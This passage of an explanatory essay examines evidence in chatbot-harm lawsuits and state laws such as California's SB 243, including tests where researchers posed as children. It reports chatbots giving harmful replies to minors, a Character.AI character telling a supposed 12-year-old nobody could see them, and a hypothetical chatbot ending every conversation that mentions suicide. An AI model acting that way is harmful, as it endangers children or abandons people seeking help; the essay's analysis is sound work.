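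Later suits also allege that officials responsible for OpenAI's public image overruled its safety team, which had recommended reporting the account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports both the allegation and the company's denial. Emails and meeting notes could settle who recommended what, without anyone having to measure ChatGPT's effect on the shooter's thinking.

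Those records would not settle whether the decision was unreasonable at the time, because the staff who reviewed the account did not know that its owner would kill someone. Suppose OpenAI sees 1,000 equally alarming accounts in a year and one of their owners attacks someone. Reporting all of them might prevent the attack, but it would also send the police after 999 other people. To judge such a policy fairly, a court would need to see the other flagged accounts as well as the shooter's. If the safety team did single out this account, however, the company would find it harder to argue that the danger was clear only in hindsight.

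### Researchers posing as children

Researchers have used test accounts to study chatbots as well as social media feeds. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It also repeatedly sent 60 prompts to the model through OpenAI's API and classed 53 per cent of the 1,200 replies as harmful.

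The campaign group ParentsTogether Action used children's accounts on Character.AI for 50 hours in 2025 and recorded 669 harmful exchanges, or about one every four and a half minutes. Character.AI said it could not comment on how the researchers had designed the tests because it had not seen the report before publication, and stressed that its characters were for entertainment.

Like tests with simulated patients, these tests show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails for real children. A company can fairly object to leading questions, or to an API test that skips protections built into the app. But if a company promises that its chatbot never has sexual conversations with children, one genuine example refutes that promise, however hard the tester had to push.

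The age on the account also affects what a test shows. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a Character.AI conversation, now in the bankruptcy file, with a researcher who was pretending to be 12. The character, presented as a 21-year-old man, assured her that nobody could see them. If the researcher had registered as a child, the filter for minors failed. If she had registered as an adult and mentioned her age only in conversation, the app failed to act on an obvious clue, which is a different fault with a different remedy.

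Brinsa also reports a test of ChatGPT's parental alerts, in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Two failures are enough to show that parents can't rely on the alerts, but with only four accounts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. Running the same test on 400 accounts would be cheap and harm nobody, and if half of them failed again, the range would narrow to roughly 45 to 55 per cent.

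### State laws that replace harm with duties

American states have started to write some of these safeguards into law. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, including general assistants that can sustain a relationship with a user. An inspector could check for most of what it requires, and companies do not have to prove that users are mentally healthy.

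| Concern | Duty under SB 243 | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Users mistake the chatbot for a person | Disclose that it is AI if a reasonable person could be misled | Open the app |
| Suicide and self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol that includes referral to crisis services | Read it, then send test messages |
| Children talk for hours | Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | Leave a test account running |
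| Sexual material reaches children | Take reasonable measures to prevent it | Test accounts, plus a judgement about what is reasonable |
| Nobody knows the scale | Report crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027 | Compare the report with the company's logs |

New York requires chatbots to have a crisis protocol and give regular reminders, for adults as well as children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, found that 16 states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, out of more than 30 where legislators had proposed them. The laws mostly address dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten have specific rules for minors.

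Each duty addresses only part of the concern behind it. A teenager who talks to a companion for half an hour, ten times a day, may never see a three-hour reminder. The company also owes the reminder only if it knows the user is a minor, so it has a reason not to find out. The annual report could also mislead. If a company improves its software and detects twice as many people in crisis, its referrals will double even though nobody's condition has changed. A company that misses most crises will report a reassuringly low number.

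SB 243 also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation without waiting for a regulator, but only if the violation injured them. Someone who was never shown a required reminder can easily prove that it didn't appear, but must then show that its absence harmed them. Causation therefore still has to be proved, but at a later stage.

There is little evidence yet about whether these duties work. JCOTS describes such measures as "untested policy solutions", and California's first reports are not due until 2027. The duties could even backfire. In *Reminders That Chatbots Are Not Human Are Risky* (2026), Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that frequent reminders might distress isolated people, who usually know they are talking to a machine and may feel more alone when reminded of it. Their claim does not come from a trial, but companies could test it by varying how often randomly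 chosen adults see the reminder.

JCOTS recommends legislation even though it accepts that there is little evidence of a general causal link between particular design features and emotional harm. It argues that social media companies' voluntary promises mostly failed while legislators waited for better science. It wants laws that target design features, make companies disclose more, and require the state to review the results. Disclosure may be the most useful part, because it would produce some of the missing evidence. Rules on design are harder to write. An inspector can check for a crisis protocol in minutes, but a rule against sycophancy needs an agreed way to measure it, which laboratories don't yet have.

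### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the dispute over these cases comes from using one kind of evidence to answer a question that needs another.

| Evidence | Does the harm exist? | How common is it? | Did the chatbot cause it? | Did the company know? | Did a safeguard fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a checkable duty (Replika) | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Information a company must hand over (FTC orders) | If the company looked for it | Often the best source | Only if the company ran a comparison | Yes | Often |
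| Transcript (Raine) | Yes, for one person | No | Partly, from the order of events | Only with moderation records | Yes |
| Internal records (Tumbler Ridge) | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | Yes | Often |
| Test accounts (Character.AI) | Bad replies, but no injury | No | No | Once testers report the result | Yes |

No single type of evidence reliably establishes causation, so families will need several. A transcript shows what the chatbot told a child, moderation records show that the company's software flagged the conversation, and a test account can show that the same fault affects other users. An expert could add results from trials of the design feature in question. This evidence doesn't prove what the child would have done without the chatbot, but a civil court only has to decide what is more likely than not.

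A regulator considering a general rule can often ignore the cause of a particular death, but it needs to know how common the harm is and whether the rule would reduce it. Transcripts are poor evidence of either, and so is the number of lawsuits, because most people who are harmed never sue and lawyers choose the strongest cases.

### Privacy and the loss of help

People confide in chatbots, so chat logs are good evidence, but disclosing them can be a serious intrusion. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the chat logs of her former boyfriend, whom she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She had a strong reason to ask because she feared for her safety. But users who expect a court to read their messages may stop describing violent or suicidal thoughts, even to a chatbot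 that would have referred them to a doctor.

Another risk is that users' chat histories could be sold in a bankruptcy. Brinsa reports a $10 million bid for a package that includes Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The terms would not require asking users for permission again. Researchers and advertisers could both learn a great deal from those histories.

Strict rules can also deprive people of chatbots that help them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns against moral panic and against copying age checks and blanket bans from social media law. She prefers parental controls, transparency and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Her concern about lost benefits has some support, since trials have found that certain therapy chatbots reduce depression. It is a weaker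 objection to rules requiring disclosure or a crisis protocol, because these leave the chatbot available.

A crisis protocol can go too far. A company worried about lawsuits could have its chatbot end every conversation in which someone mentions suicide. The company would then have no harmful transcripts to explain, and its test results would look excellent. But someone who would have accepted a helpline number the third time it was suggested would be left alone after the first, and the company would have no record of what happened next.
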